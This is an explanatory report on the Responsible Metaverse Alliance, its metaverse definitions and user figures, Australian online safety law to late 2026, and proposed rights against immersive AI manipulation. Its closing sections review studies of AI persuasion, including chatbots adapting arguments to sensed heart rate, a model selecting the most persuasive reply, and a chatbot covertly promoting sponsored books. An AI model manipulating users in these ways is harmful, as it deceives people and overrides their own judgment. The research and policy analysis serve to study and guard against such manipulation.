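# Catriona Wallace and the Responsible Metaverse Alliance on governing immersive technology

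## Catriona Wallace, the Alliance and what they mean by the metaverse

The Responsible Metaverse Alliance is an Australian social enterprise that urges governments to regulate virtual worlds before most people use them. Catriona Wallace, a technology entrepreneur who writes and speaks on responsible artificial intelligence, launched it in July 2022. Nine months earlier, Facebook had renamed itself Meta and made the metaverse its business plan. The word comes from Neal Stephenson's science-fiction novel *Snow Crash* and loosely means lasting, shared, three-dimensional worlds that people enter as avatars, the figures that represent them. The loose definition is a problem because the Alliance's case for urgency rests partly on how many people already use the metaverse, and that number depends on which worlds are counted.

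### Wallace and the founding of the Alliance

Wallace worked in AI before she turned to the metaverse. She holds a doctorate in organisational behaviour and, according to Day One's *Dr Catriona Wallace*, an undated profile on a podcast network's site, served as a police officer early in her career. Her machine-learning company, Flamingo AI, was among the first AI companies on the Australian stock exchange; the profile dates its exit to 2020. She also founded Ethical AI Advisory, now part of the Gradient Institute, an Australian body that researches responsible AI. She co-wrote *Checkmate Humanity: The How and Why of Responsible AI*, published in August 2022, a month after the Alliance's launch. The Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *About Us* page lists her as the Alliance's founder, a director of the Gradient Institute and chair of Boab AI, a venture capital fund.

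According to the same page, the Alliance began with a group of technologists, ethicists and human rights specialists. They saw benefits in virtual worlds but feared especially for women, children and vulnerable people, and they decided to address politicians, officials and regulators. Much of the Alliance's technical argument comes from its chief scientist, Louis Rosenberg, who built an early system for mixing real and virtual objects at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in 1992 and later founded the virtual reality company Immersion. Sarah Klain, the chief executive, sits on the metaverse expert group of INTERPOL, the international police organisation.

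The Alliance's *Charter* has four pillars. One is guidance for designers, artists and suppliers on the social norms of virtual worlds, with no government involvement. Another is regulation of platforms, through anything from protocols to laws. A third is "bridging of worlds", meaning that virtual, digital and physical life should work together and that virtual worlds should connect with one another. The last is inclusion, especially of underserved communities.

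The charter puts the burden of proof on companies, which is more striking than its pillars. A company that wants to run a metaverse platform should have to show that its greater control over what people experience does not put them at greater risk. Social media companies had less power to influence behaviour and still did serious damage, so by analogy companies with more power should provide proof in advance. That seems a fair reason for caution. As a forecast, it also depends on virtual worlds growing to roughly the size of social media, or at least reaching many of the people whom social media harmed.

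The Alliance's ultimate goal is a "responsible metaverse". Its *Responsible Metaverse Definitions & Strategy* defines this as one whose makers put the well-being of participants, society and the environment at the centre, and whose platform providers are accountable for harm related to the design, deployment or operation of their systems. A working definition in the Alliance's *Metaverse Policy Think Tank* (2022), the summary of an October 2022 meeting with regulators, is broader and would hold platforms to account for any harm "that might be caused". The difference matters when one user attacks another, because under the narrower wording somebody has to connect the attack to how the company built or ran the platform.

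The Alliance's *Ethical Metaverse Principles* adds detail through eleven principles. Accountability means that outsiders can identify the people responsible for each phase of a system's life, and that humans can oversee the system. Explainability means that a company can explain to others how its system works, including to someone who wants to contest a decision. Most of the eleven would suit a bank's lending algorithm about as well as a virtual world, which may reflect Wallace's background.

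### One word, several meanings

Virtual reality surrounds the senses with computer-made content, usually through a headset that responds as the wearer moves. Augmented reality lays such content over the real world, for instance by adding text or graphics to a view of a street. Mixed reality combines virtual and physical elements more closely, and haptic devices add touch. "Extended reality" (XR) is the umbrella term for these immersive technologies. The Alliance points out that none of them is a metaverse by itself. For example, a mechanic who sees repair instructions floating over an engine is using augmented reality but has not entered a shared world.

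Rosenberg defines the metaverse as lasting, immersive, simulated worlds that groups of people experience at the same time, in the first person, with a strong sense of one another's presence. *The Metaverse and Standards* (Wallace and Rosenberg, 2023), a white paper for Australia's main standards body, Standards Australia, prints this definition next to a rival one from the XR Safety Initiative (XRSI), a non-profit that develops safety standards. Wallace and Rosenberg wrote the paper with two colleagues from XRSI. XRSI's definition requires presence, persistence, immersion and interoperability. Interoperability means that people can move freely from one virtual world to another, which today's large platforms mostly don't allow. The white paper acknowledges that thinking differs "even amongst our own team".

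Their definition of the metaverse varies most visibly in how they classify Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users. Wallace and Rosenberg first follow the consultancy McKinsey, which counts immersive software whether or not it needs a headset, and name Roblox, with over 58 million daily users in 2022, and the game Fortnite as two of the largest metaverse platforms. The next page lists Roblox among closed worlds "that are not the Metaverse". The page after that includes it in a magazine's ranking of top metaverse platforms.

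VRChat, a social platform popular with headset owners, is also on the list of exclusions. Yet when discussing harassment, the white paper calls it "a popular Metaverse platform" and relies on it for evidence from inside a virtual world. In November 2023, the Alliance's second *Policing in the Metaverse* paper stretched the term further to mean immersive technologies in general, although the Alliance's own definitions page rejects equating the two.

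Other organisations also disagree about whether the metaverse exists yet. UNICEF's *What happens to children when the physical and virtual worlds merge* says it does not, and describes Roblox, Minecraft and Fortnite as early signs of it. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, calls Roblox and Fortnite the most popular metaverse platforms of the day in its *Overview of the Metaverse*. This inconsistency matters more for regulators than for think tanks, because a regulator's definition decides who has to obey its rules. A rule based on XRSI's four tests would bind almost nobody at present, while one based on McKinsey's reading would bind some of the biggest games that children play.

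Engelbrecht (2026) argues in *The governance gap*, an opinion editorial published in *Internet Policy Review* in September, that definitions of this kind have cut policy off from existing scholarship. He accuses technology companies and global bodies, including INTERPOL and the World Economic Forum, of treating virtual worlds as if they had begun in 2021, although the text-based world MUD1 opened in 1979. Following the anthropologist Tom Boellstorff, he lists four false requirements: that a metaverse must use virtual reality, be interoperable, be massive and run on cryptocurrency. People built working economies, property systems and forms of government in older virtual worlds without any of these. Players of the online role-playing game EverQuest formed guilds and alliances with their own norms and ways of handling conflict. Communities in other virtual worlds used reputation systems and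 tribunals for similar purposes.

Engelbrecht's criticism applies only partly to the Alliance. Wallace and Rosenberg reject cryptocurrency as a requirement, and their McKinsey-based count does not require headsets. But the criticism does apply on interoperability. XRSI's test excludes Second Life, one of the worlds that researchers have studied most closely, and with it much of the evidence on how such places work. The charter says that anyone predicting metaverse risks should look to online gaming, but its references are news stories, blogs and company pages rather than research. The closest it gets to the older worlds is a 2009 BBC article asking what happened to Second Life. Kavya Pearlman of XRSI, a co-author of the white paper, did have practical experience of these worlds, because she once ran security for Second Life.

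That research could have given the Alliance only limited help, however, because a guild can discipline a player who cheats or bullies but not the company that owns the servers and collects the data. Rosenberg sees that company as the danger, and regulation as the only remedy. The older definition that Engelbrecht favours would still have spared the Alliance some confusion. It describes a lasting network of people who appear as avatars and meet in real time over networked computers, which fits Roblox, VRChat and Second Life.

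### Half a billion users

The Alliance's June 2023 discussion paper, *Policing in the Metaverse*, opens by stating that almost half a billion people regularly use the metaverse and that eight in ten of them are young. An appendix gives the number as 470 million. The source is a post by Metaversed, a consultancy, although the post's title gives the figure as 400 million. Metaversed's count was rising quickly. *Companies need to be socially responsible in the metaverse too*, a Fortune column by four business writers, reports that it rose from 373 million monthly users in early 2022 to more than 500 million a year later.

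Neither the Alliance's paper nor the column lists the platforms behind the total, but its size strongly suggests that most of it comes from platforms that don't need a headset. The Fortune column puts gaming platforms such as Fortnite and Roblox at 200 million users a month in 2022, and nothing that depended on headsets came close. Wallace and Rosenberg say that Horizon Worlds, Meta's own virtual world, aimed for 500,000 daily users in 2022 and did not reach 200,000. Even that is probably too generous. ABI Research's *ifland, ZEPETO, and Metaverse Seoul Represent the Best of the New Metaverse* reports a fall from 300,000 to about 200,000 *monthly* users by late 2022, so "daily" in the white paper looks like a mistake. On either reading, Horizon Worlds would account for fewer than one in two thousand of the Alliance's 470 million.

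So the headline number is almost certainly about games that mostly young people play on phones, consoles and computers. It is a good reason to protect children on Roblox, but it doesn't show how many people wear equipment that can follow their gaze or read their pulse, and the Alliance's gravest warnings are about that equipment. The white paper cites a survey of 1,001 Australians in which only 8% said they had ever accessed the metaverse.

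Forecasts of the metaverse's economic value vary just as widely. The charter uses a forecast from the data company Statista of a US$678.8 billion market in 2030. The white paper uses a McKinsey estimate that the metaverse could generate up to US$5 trillion in value by the same year. That is more than seven times as much, though the two firms are not measuring quite the same thing.

### Where things stand in 2026

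The screen-based side of the metaverse has kept most of its users. *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that Roblox averaged 138 million users a day in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than double the white paper's figure for 2022, though 9% below the same quarter of 2025. Part of the drop came from the previous year's hit games fading, but *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) also blames new safety and moderation tools, which reduced engagement. The Alliance called safety "a commercial imperative" in its June 2023 paper. Roblox's experience suggests the opposite, at least in the short run, and if safety measures drive users away, the case for making them compulsory gets stronger.

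Horizon Worlds has moved away from VR, the opposite of what Meta promised. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that Meta decided in March 2026 to make it mobile-only, then within days kept headset support for the older worlds. In September the company confirmed that most of it would move to Horizon Create, an app for making and playing mobile games. Luna gives no user count.

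Headset sales are also falling. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*, which uses data from the research firm Omdia, puts worldwide shipments at 1.9 million in the first half of 2026. XR glasses made up about a quarter of that, up from a tenth, so shipments of everything else roughly halved, from about 2.8 million to 1.4 million. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) shows smaller falls in the second quarter, of 22% for mixed-reality headsets and 38% for pure VR headsets. These figures measure sales, and people may keep using headsets they already own.

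Shipments of smart glasses rose 167% year over year in the first quarter, according to *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026). Glasses that only add information to a street are not a metaverse under the Alliance's definition. Yet Wallace and Rosenberg warned in 2023 about eyewear that records which shop windows people look into and for how long. If that happens, it may well be on ordinary streets, without a virtual world, and a rule that covers only "the metaverse" could miss it.

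The Alliance seems to have gone quiet before any of this happened. Its June 2023 policing paper was to be the first of three, but the Alliance's *Resources* page, which has a 2024 copyright line, lists only two. The second, from November 2023, is the newest dated paper there. The Alliance's *Initiatives* page still invites people to register for events held in October 2023. Wallace's profile at Day One still lists her as the Alliance's founder, but it introduces her as an AI ethicist. The later book it credits to her, *Rapid Transformation*, is part of her work on how leaders should change as machines grow more intelligent.

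## The October 2022 meeting with regulators and the case for acting early

The Metaverse Policy Think Tank met on 5 October 2022, about three months after Wallace launched the Alliance. She brought together a state minister, several commissioners, police and New Zealand officials to discuss regulating the metaverse. The Alliance wanted to find ways of working with policy makers and to learn whether they would join a global forum on the subject. The fullest record is a summary by Wallace and her team. It rarely attributes remarks, so readers can easily mistake one person's opinion for the view of the whole meeting.

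### Who came and what they discussed

The attendee list in the Responsible Metaverse Alliance's summary has 23 entries. Victor Dominello, then the New South Wales minister for digital and customer service, gave an opening statement. So did Julie Inman Grant, who heads Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety; Nicole Matejic of New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs; and Kavya Pearlman of XRSI. The Australian Human Rights Commission, the competition regulator, the Department of Home Affairs and the New South Wales police also attended. No large platform company is on the list. The Alliance held a separate meeting for people who build virtual worlds two weeks later.

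During the opening discussion, participants called for a "seatbelt moment" in the design of virtual worlds, an "eject button" for users in trouble, and legal notices that would force platforms to reveal how they work. One participant said the metaverse feels 10 or 20 years away to most people. New Zealand had already given an introductory talk on it to 600 public servants.

The second discussion covered work under way. The agenda lists five speakers: Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay, Superintendent Julie Boon of the New South Wales police, Rob Forsyth of Crime Stoppers, Michael Schwager of the intellectual property office and Elizabeth Tydd, the state's information commissioner. The most concrete problem raised was in policing. An officer who received a report of a sexual assault in a virtual world would not necessarily have a process to follow, and it was unclear where such an offence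 had taken place.

Rosenberg led the third discussion, on risks. In the fourth, on regulation, participants tried to distinguish influence from manipulation and proposed a "right to know" whether an avatar is run by AI. They also asked who anonymous users are anonymous to, since the platform usually knows their identity even when other users don't, and who may retire the avatar of an Indigenous Australian who has died, given cultural sensitivities about showing pictures of the dead.

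The last discussion was about the Alliance's future as a global convener. Someone suggested that Australia and New Zealand could together petition the United Nations for a treaty. eSafety wanted to update its risk assessment tools for the metaverse, the closest thing to a regulator's commitment in the summary.

### Rosenberg's three dangers and the six recommendations

Rosenberg sorted the risks by who causes them. Other users may harass, bully or assault people, and he proposed that platforms moderate this behavior. He expected moderation to be harder than on social media because the abuse happens in real time, as he explains in iTnews' *Regulating the metaverse*. Criminals may steal someone's avatar and voice to pose as a colleague or relative, or an adult may pose as a child. He proposed platform security and identity verification to counter these threats.

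Rosenberg's third danger was the platform companies themselves, which would be able to track what people do, infer what they feel and use both to influence them. For this danger, he thought "the only solution is regulation". The summary does not include his reason, but it is fairly clear. A platform has some commercial interest in protecting its customers from bullies and thieves, but much less in protecting them from itself if its income depends on influencing them. Rosenberg blamed this business model rather than the technology, and hoped that early rules would make companies compete on something other than tracking and persuasion. A company that stopped profiling on its own would risk losing revenue to its rivals, but a ban would apply to them all.

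His remedies conflict in one respect. Identity verification makes impersonation harder, but it can also tell the platform exactly whom it is profiling.

The summary suggests six specific measures to governments:

1. A ban on profiling people by their behaviour.
2. A ban on profiling them by their emotions.
3. Clear labels on promotional content, above all when it targets particular people.
4. No immersive advertising to children.
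5. No live biometric or emotional data in interactive content, apart from approved health and wellness uses.
6. Monitoring of extremist groups that organise in virtual worlds.

Five of these deal with Rosenberg's third danger. Only the sixth touches on the crime and extremism that worried many of the officials, and none would help the police officer with the assault report. A longer list of eleven policy areas includes policing, child protection and intellectual property, but mostly as headings. The specific measures seem to reflect Rosenberg's presentation much more than a consensus of the people in the room.

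The summary records no vote on the six measures and no agency's support for them, so the competition regulator's attendance, for example, is not evidence that it favoured a ban on emotional profiling. *RMA Think Tanks*, the Responsible Metaverse Alliance's web page about its meetings, reports agreement only on the need for a global policy forum. It also reports that Inman Grant and Pearlman wanted children's experience treated as a distinct priority, while Rosenberg wanted transparency about AI-driven avatars.

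### What became of the plans

Most of the Alliance's next steps needed government funding or attention. It planned to ask the federal government to fund a Metaverse Experience Centre, where policy makers could try the technology. A meeting was being arranged with the federal minister Ed Husic, who already had a paper calling for federal action on responsible metaverse research and a forum. Dominello said that New South Wales would release a metaverse strategy in November 2022, with support from the Gradient Institute, where Wallace is a director.

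A year later, the Alliance's web page listed no results. Alongside notices for October 2023, it still describes the state strategy as forthcoming, invites policy makers to join the global effort and lists an experience lab among the things the Alliance "may undertake". This is weak evidence, because the Alliance clearly did not maintain the page carefully, but it would probably have mentioned winning federal funding. Dominello, the most senior politician at the meeting, left parliament at the March 2023 state election, when his government lost office. Regulators also had an alternative to the Alliance's forum, since a Global Online Safety Regulators Network was due to start in November 2022.

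### The case for acting early

The Alliance wanted rules in place before platforms settled on how to make money. According to the summary, it is "very tricky to re-engineer a highly profitable platform to be safer" once it has millions of users. Wallace told iTnews that the alternative was to retrofit regulation "after the horse has completely bolted".

This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can control it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and habits have formed around it, and control is slow and expensive. The Alliance argues that regulators can foresee the effects this time because they have already seen what went wrong with social media.

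That reply works for harassment and fraud, which virtual worlds share with the rest of the internet, but less well for avatars that read a customer's pulse and adjust their sales pitch, because social media had no equivalent. Regulators also had little direct evidence. In the eSafety Commissioner's undated article *Staying virtuous in the world of virtual reality*, Inman Grant says her office has not yet received any reports of misuse of immersive technology, though she expects problems as more people use it.

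The meeting's summary projected that the metaverse might reach mainstream use in three to five years, between October 2025 and October 2027. Headset sales are falling and Meta is moving Horizon Worlds to phones, so headset worlds are very unlikely to become mainstream in the ten months that remain. If Roblox counts as a metaverse, the metaverse was already mainstream when the Alliance made its forecast, and it was too late to act before Roblox's business model became established.

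Rosenberg also predicted that AI-run promotional avatars were two or three years away. He was more accurate about the AI than the avatars, since ChatGPT appeared eight weeks after the meeting, but people now talk to AI systems mostly on ordinary screens. Some scholars still describe the metaverse as pressing, including Mendis (2026), whose September editorial calls it an "urgent challenge" for governance in the European Union.

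A wrong forecast doesn't defeat the case for acting early, because acting early means acting before the outcome is certain. But it does raise the question of how much harm a mistaken rule would do. One participant warned the meeting not to overregulate and another asked how to regulate without stifling innovation, and the summary doesn't resolve either point. The harm depends heavily on the rule. A ban on using heart-rate data to sell things would have cost companies very little in 2022 and would cost little now, while an agency set up to license virtual worlds used through headsets would have had few companies to license.

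Collingridge trusted forecasting less than decisions that people can easily correct later. Most of the six recommendations would be fairly easy to correct. The ban on behavioural profiling would be the hardest because it is so broad. A virtual world has to track movement to work, and a platform might need to profile behaviour to notice an adult who keeps approaching children.

### What eSafety could already do

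The Alliance's summary describes the metaverse as "currently ungoverned", which was an exaggeration in Australia. The Online Safety Act 2021 mostly targets types of harm rather than technology, so it can apply in a virtual world. eSafety had also published a position statement on immersive technology in December 2020, well before the Alliance existed.

The updated statement, the eSafety Commissioner's *Immersive technologies* (2025), explains how the Act applied as of May 2025. eSafety takes complaints about cyberbullying of children, abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted content. It can require the removal of certain material, and it enforces codes and standards across eight sections of the online industry. It can also compel companies to report on how they meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations.

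Several of these rules may apply at once when someone uses a headset. The headset's maker may come under a code for equipment, and the store that supplies the software probably comes under a code for app stores. The virtual world may fall under a standard for websites and apps, and under another for messaging services if users can chat.

The weakness of the complaints schemes is that they mainly provide for removing material. If one avatar gropes another in a virtual room and nobody records it, there is nothing to remove and no web address to show where it happened. The police raised much the same difficulty in 2022.

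eSafety tries to prevent such incidents through Safety by Design, which has three principles:

- **Service provider responsibility:** the company looks for ways people could abuse its product and removes them, so that safety does not fall on users alone.
- **User empowerment and autonomy:** the company gives people tools that they can use quickly, such as a mute function that works when they cover their ears.
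- **Transparency and accountability:** the company publishes its safety policies and reports on abuse and on how well its safety features work.

Horizon Worlds addresses the evidence problem by continually recording the last few minutes of a user's interactions. When the user makes a report, it saves the previous two minutes, and it deletes recordings that nobody submits. Safety by Design is voluntary, however, so a recommendation in its principles doesn't oblige any company to build a system like this.

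eSafety and the Alliance agree on timing. In its 2025 statement, eSafety urges companies to act before immersive technology becomes as common as social media, so that they won't have to retrofit safety later. It is more cautious about the metaverse itself, calling a fully interconnected version "speculative", and wants a balance between general laws and rules for particular technologies. It cites the Alliance's 2023 white paper in one of more than eighty footnotes, to support the modest point that new kinds of participant may emerge as the metaverse develops. The citation shows that eSafety's staff knew the paper, but it is little evidence that the paper shaped their policy.

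Australia's competition, media, privacy and online safety regulators published a joint working paper on immersive technology in September 2025. According to MLex (2025), they warned that the technology could collect personal and sensitive information on a large scale. This warning is closer to Rosenberg's third danger than most of eSafety's own work is, which focuses on abuse between users.

### Australian law in late 2026

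Since the meeting, Australia has passed two major online safety laws, neither specifically about the metaverse, and put pressure on the largest virtual world. The first law, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care*. The Minister for Communications can exclude services from it, according to the minister's *Explanatory Statement, Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (2025). Young Australian children were still using Roblox eight months after the law took effect.

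eSafety dealt with Roblox separately. Its tests found that adults could send connection requests to young children without parental consent, and that adults and children could interact in forums outside games without a parent's approval. In August 2026 it obtained an undertaking from Roblox that a court can enforce, as The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026) reports. The company had three months to make the changes or face possible court action, according to Begeek's *Le régulateur australien met Roblox au pied du mur* (2026). In October eSafety warned that some major companies were still doing too little to keep children safe and threatened further penalties, as The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026) reports. All this happened without a metaverse law, which suggests that for child safety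 at least, enforcement mattered more than a new category of regulation.

Parliament passed the second law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. It requires online services to reduce foreseeable harm before it occurs. The government says the law covers games, apps and AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The maximum penalty is 5% of a company's global revenue. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) adds that the law supersedes the industry codes and lets social media users sue companies directly.

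The government attributes the law to a statutory review, and there is no good reason to credit the Alliance. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports the review's finding that the 2021 Act had not kept pace with change. The Act required such a review, and HSF Kramer's *Online safety in the dawn of immersive technologies and the metaverse* (2023) had pointed to that requirement as a way for the law to adapt to the metaverse. The requirement is also close to Collingridge's recommendation that a rule come with a date for correcting it.

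The new duty of care could apply to headset makers as well as the companies that run virtual worlds. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the September draft that Parliament later amended, covers social media, messaging services, other apps and websites, and suppliers of equipment used with them. Providers would have to assess their risks in writing every year and before any change that could add new ones. The Alliance similarly wants companies to prove their platforms safe in advance, but under the draft each company would do its own assessment, and eSafety would see it only on request.

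The draft does much less about Rosenberg's third danger. It defines a safe online environment mainly as one that protects people from listed kinds of seriously harmful material and conduct, including support for terrorist organisations. The list omits emotional profiling and disguised advertising. The draft also protects children from harm caused by design features such as endless feeds and systems that use account data to select material. An AI avatar that used a child's history to choose its sales pitch might count as such a system. The minister could later add to the list of those design features. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) also finds the definition narrow, and doubts that the duty would in practice cover risks to democracy or fundamental rights.

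Privacy law may do more for children. A Children's Online Privacy Code is due by 10 December 2026 and will set out how services that children are likely to use must handle personal information.

The politics of the duty of care partly support Wallace's warning about retrofitting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Parliament that the dangers "were unforeseen when the digital world was young", which closely matches the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Parliament was still able to regulate mature companies, but the vote came two years after the government announced the duty. The government needed a deal with the Greens to get the bill through the Senate, and the US ambassador objected to the burden on American companies. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

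## The 2023 white paper and its four rights against manipulation

Seven months after the meeting with regulators, Rosenberg's warning about platform companies became the main recommendation of a white paper for Standards Australia. Wallace led the project and wrote the paper with Rosenberg, Kavya Pearlman and Bhanujeet Choudhary, XRSI's chief of staff. The federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources supported the work. Standards Australia intended to set up an expert committee to develop such standards further, according to its *Metaverse risks & consumer safety requirements highlighted in new whitepaper* (2023). The metaverse standard it published two years later, AS 5402:2025, covers children's safety.

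Wallace and Rosenberg listed dozens of possible subjects for standards, from payments to accessibility, and thought Australia could lead the world if it specialised in one. They chose "targeted influence and manipulation" because it would extend the country's existing work on online safety and suit federal industry minister Ed Husic's ambition for Australia to lead in responsible AI. These are reasons to think Australia would do this work well, not that manipulation is the worst danger. Elsewhere they described protecting children as "possibly the most important area" for Australian standards. At the launch, Wallace spoke about criminals using AI-run avatars to groom and blackmail children, crimes that none of the four proposed rights would stop.

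Standards Australia published the proposals but can't ban anything, because the specifications it writes are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Wallace and Rosenberg label each proposal "standards or regulation" and address most of them to policymakers.

### How the manipulation would work

Besides the movements it has to track, a headset may record its wearer's gaze, gait, posture, facial expressions, voice and vital signs such as heart rate. Software then estimates the wearer's emotions from these signals. If the platform stores the results, it builds a record of what the person did and felt in thousands of situations, and an AI model trained on that record may be able to predict how they will react to new ones.

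The platform can sell this ability to a sponsor. It might insert a virtual product placement, an advertised object or event that looks like a natural part of the scene. Or it might insert a virtual spokesperson, an AI-run avatar that promotes something through conversation and may pass for an ordinary user. The system monitors the person's reaction, changes its approach and tries again.

Rosenberg calls this last stage the AI manipulation problem. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he compares it to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heater on or off until the room reaches a target. In his comparison, the person is the room and the sponsor's goal is the target. The headset's sensors measure the person, and a generative AI system adjusts what the person sees and hears.

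A thermostat works because thermometers are accurate and heaters reliably warm rooms. So the analogy holds only if software can tell how a person is reacting and knowing this makes it much easier to change their mind.

### The four rights, applied to a car sale

Wallace and Rosenberg propose four "immersive rights":

1. **Experiential authenticity.** All promotional objects and virtual spokespeople must be visibly and audibly distinct, so that people recognise them as promotion.
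2. **Emotional privacy.** Software may not assess emotions at speeds, or from signs, beyond natural human ability, which rules out vital signs and "micro-expressions" too brief for people to notice. Regulators should consider banning emotional profiling of all kinds, and should ban or strictly regulate real-time emotional analysis used to persuade.
3. **Behavioural privacy.** Platforms may not store behavioural data over time, and regulators should restrict them from linking it with emotional data.
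4. **Human agency.** Governments should ban or tightly restrict AI systems that "close the loop" by persuading someone, sensing the reaction and adjusting in real time.

Rosenberg's example of a car sale shows how they would work. A man wearing AI-powered glasses sits in a coffeehouse. While he is looking elsewhere, the platform adds a lifelike couple at the next table, who start chatting about a car they have just bought. He thinks he is overhearing real customers. The couple talk about performance because his attention picks up when they mention the engine, and they drop the sound system when his attention fades.

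The right to experiential authenticity would require the couple to look and sound different from real customers. Rosenberg's 2026 proposals would also require spokespeople to say when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. The right to emotional privacy would stop the platform from using the man's pupils, breathing or blood pressure to judge his mood, and from keeping a record of his reactions to earlier sales pitches.

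The right to behavioural privacy would stop the platform from storing the fact that he lingered outside a dealership last week. The car company could still find him in its own customer records, because the rule covers only metaverse platforms. The right to human agency would stop the couple from changing the subject in response to his facial expressions. The couple would then be clearly marked and give everyone much the same pitch, roughly as a television advertisement does.

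### What software can learn from a headset

The evidence is strongest on identification. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. A model trained on five minutes of each person's head and hand movements identified the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of movement in a different session, and 73% of the time from 10 seconds.

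Everyone in that study played the same game, Beat Saber, and the researchers already had a labelled recording of each player. But the result doesn't seem limited to that game. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) reports identifying users in four commercial games with accuracy above 80% from movement and network traffic together, and about 80% from the traffic alone. A company that has recorded someone before may therefore still be able to recognise them after they change their avatar and username.

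Movement also reveals personal attributes. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their backgrounds, health and habits, then tried to infer 50 of the answers from movement. They succeeded consistently with more than 40. However, each inference was a choice between two groups, such as old and young, and for measurements like height they usually left out the people in the middle. This is much easier than estimating an unknown person's age or income. Rosenberg co-wrote both Beat Saber studies, so they are not independent support for his argument.

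The manipulation loop depends more on emotions and intentions than on identity, but researchers have studied identity far more. In *SoK*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on privacy and movement in extended reality. Of the 62 that tested ways to extract private information, 49 dealt with recognising people, seven with emotional or cognitive states, and three with behaviour, intentions or preferences. These counts reflect what researchers have studied rather than what is possible, but they show how little evidence there is about inferring emotions and intentions, the part of the mechanism that matters most.

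There are also good reasons to doubt that software reads emotions accurately. In a large 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues concluded that facial movements don't reliably show what people feel, because people express the same emotion in different ways and the same expression can have several meanings. Vital signs are ambiguous too. A heart can speed up from excitement or annoyance, and pupils respond to a picture's brightness as well as its content.

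Rosenberg's loop might still work without accurate emotion reading. The couple in the coffeehouse mostly need to know whether the man is paying attention, and his gaze is a reasonable clue to that. A platform could also learn by trial and error which reactions tend to come before a purchase, without identifying whether the customer felt joy or envy.

### Does it make AI more persuasive?

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the whole loop in *Sensed but Not Told*. They gave 24 people a VR headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

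Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across the whole experiment, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Once they knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to a third of a point. Wei and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect on opinions also shrank, though a study this small could easily miss such a change.

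These are surprisingly large effects for such crude signals, but the instructions given to the chatbot may explain part of them. When the researchers withheld the measurements, they also removed the instructions to infer and adapt. In a pilot, instructions without data rarely produced replies that judges recognised as adapted to emotion, which counts against the instructions working alone. But nobody tested the instructions with made-up heart rates, which might have worked as well as real ones. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when sensing was on, so it may simply have sounded more confident.

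Much larger experiments suggest that personal data adds little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, which supports Rosenberg's view that dialogue is especially persuasive. But personalising the arguments added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. The experiments used stated attitudes and demographic details, and a record of what had persuaded the same person before might be more useful.

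The same experiments tested a method similar to Rosenberg's thermostat, but without sensors. At each turn, a second model read the conversation, predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's opinion, and chose the best. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, but much less to that of leading commercial ones. A system can therefore adapt its persuasion using only the text of a conversation, and a ban on reading vital signs wouldn't prevent this.

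*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from giving people more information faster, in replies averaging 294 words against the debaters' 54. A virtual spokesperson would need about two minutes to say 294 words aloud, so it would probably lose much of that advantage.

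*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on selling. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly made a fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

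Salvi and colleagues also tested something close to the right to experiential authenticity. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of these "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book fell only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. People may look harder at an advertisement for a car than at one for a free e-book, but the result is still evidence against the idea that labels restore the scepticism Wallace and Rosenberg want to protect. Labels still have some value, because people have a reasonable claim to know who is paying for the advice they get.

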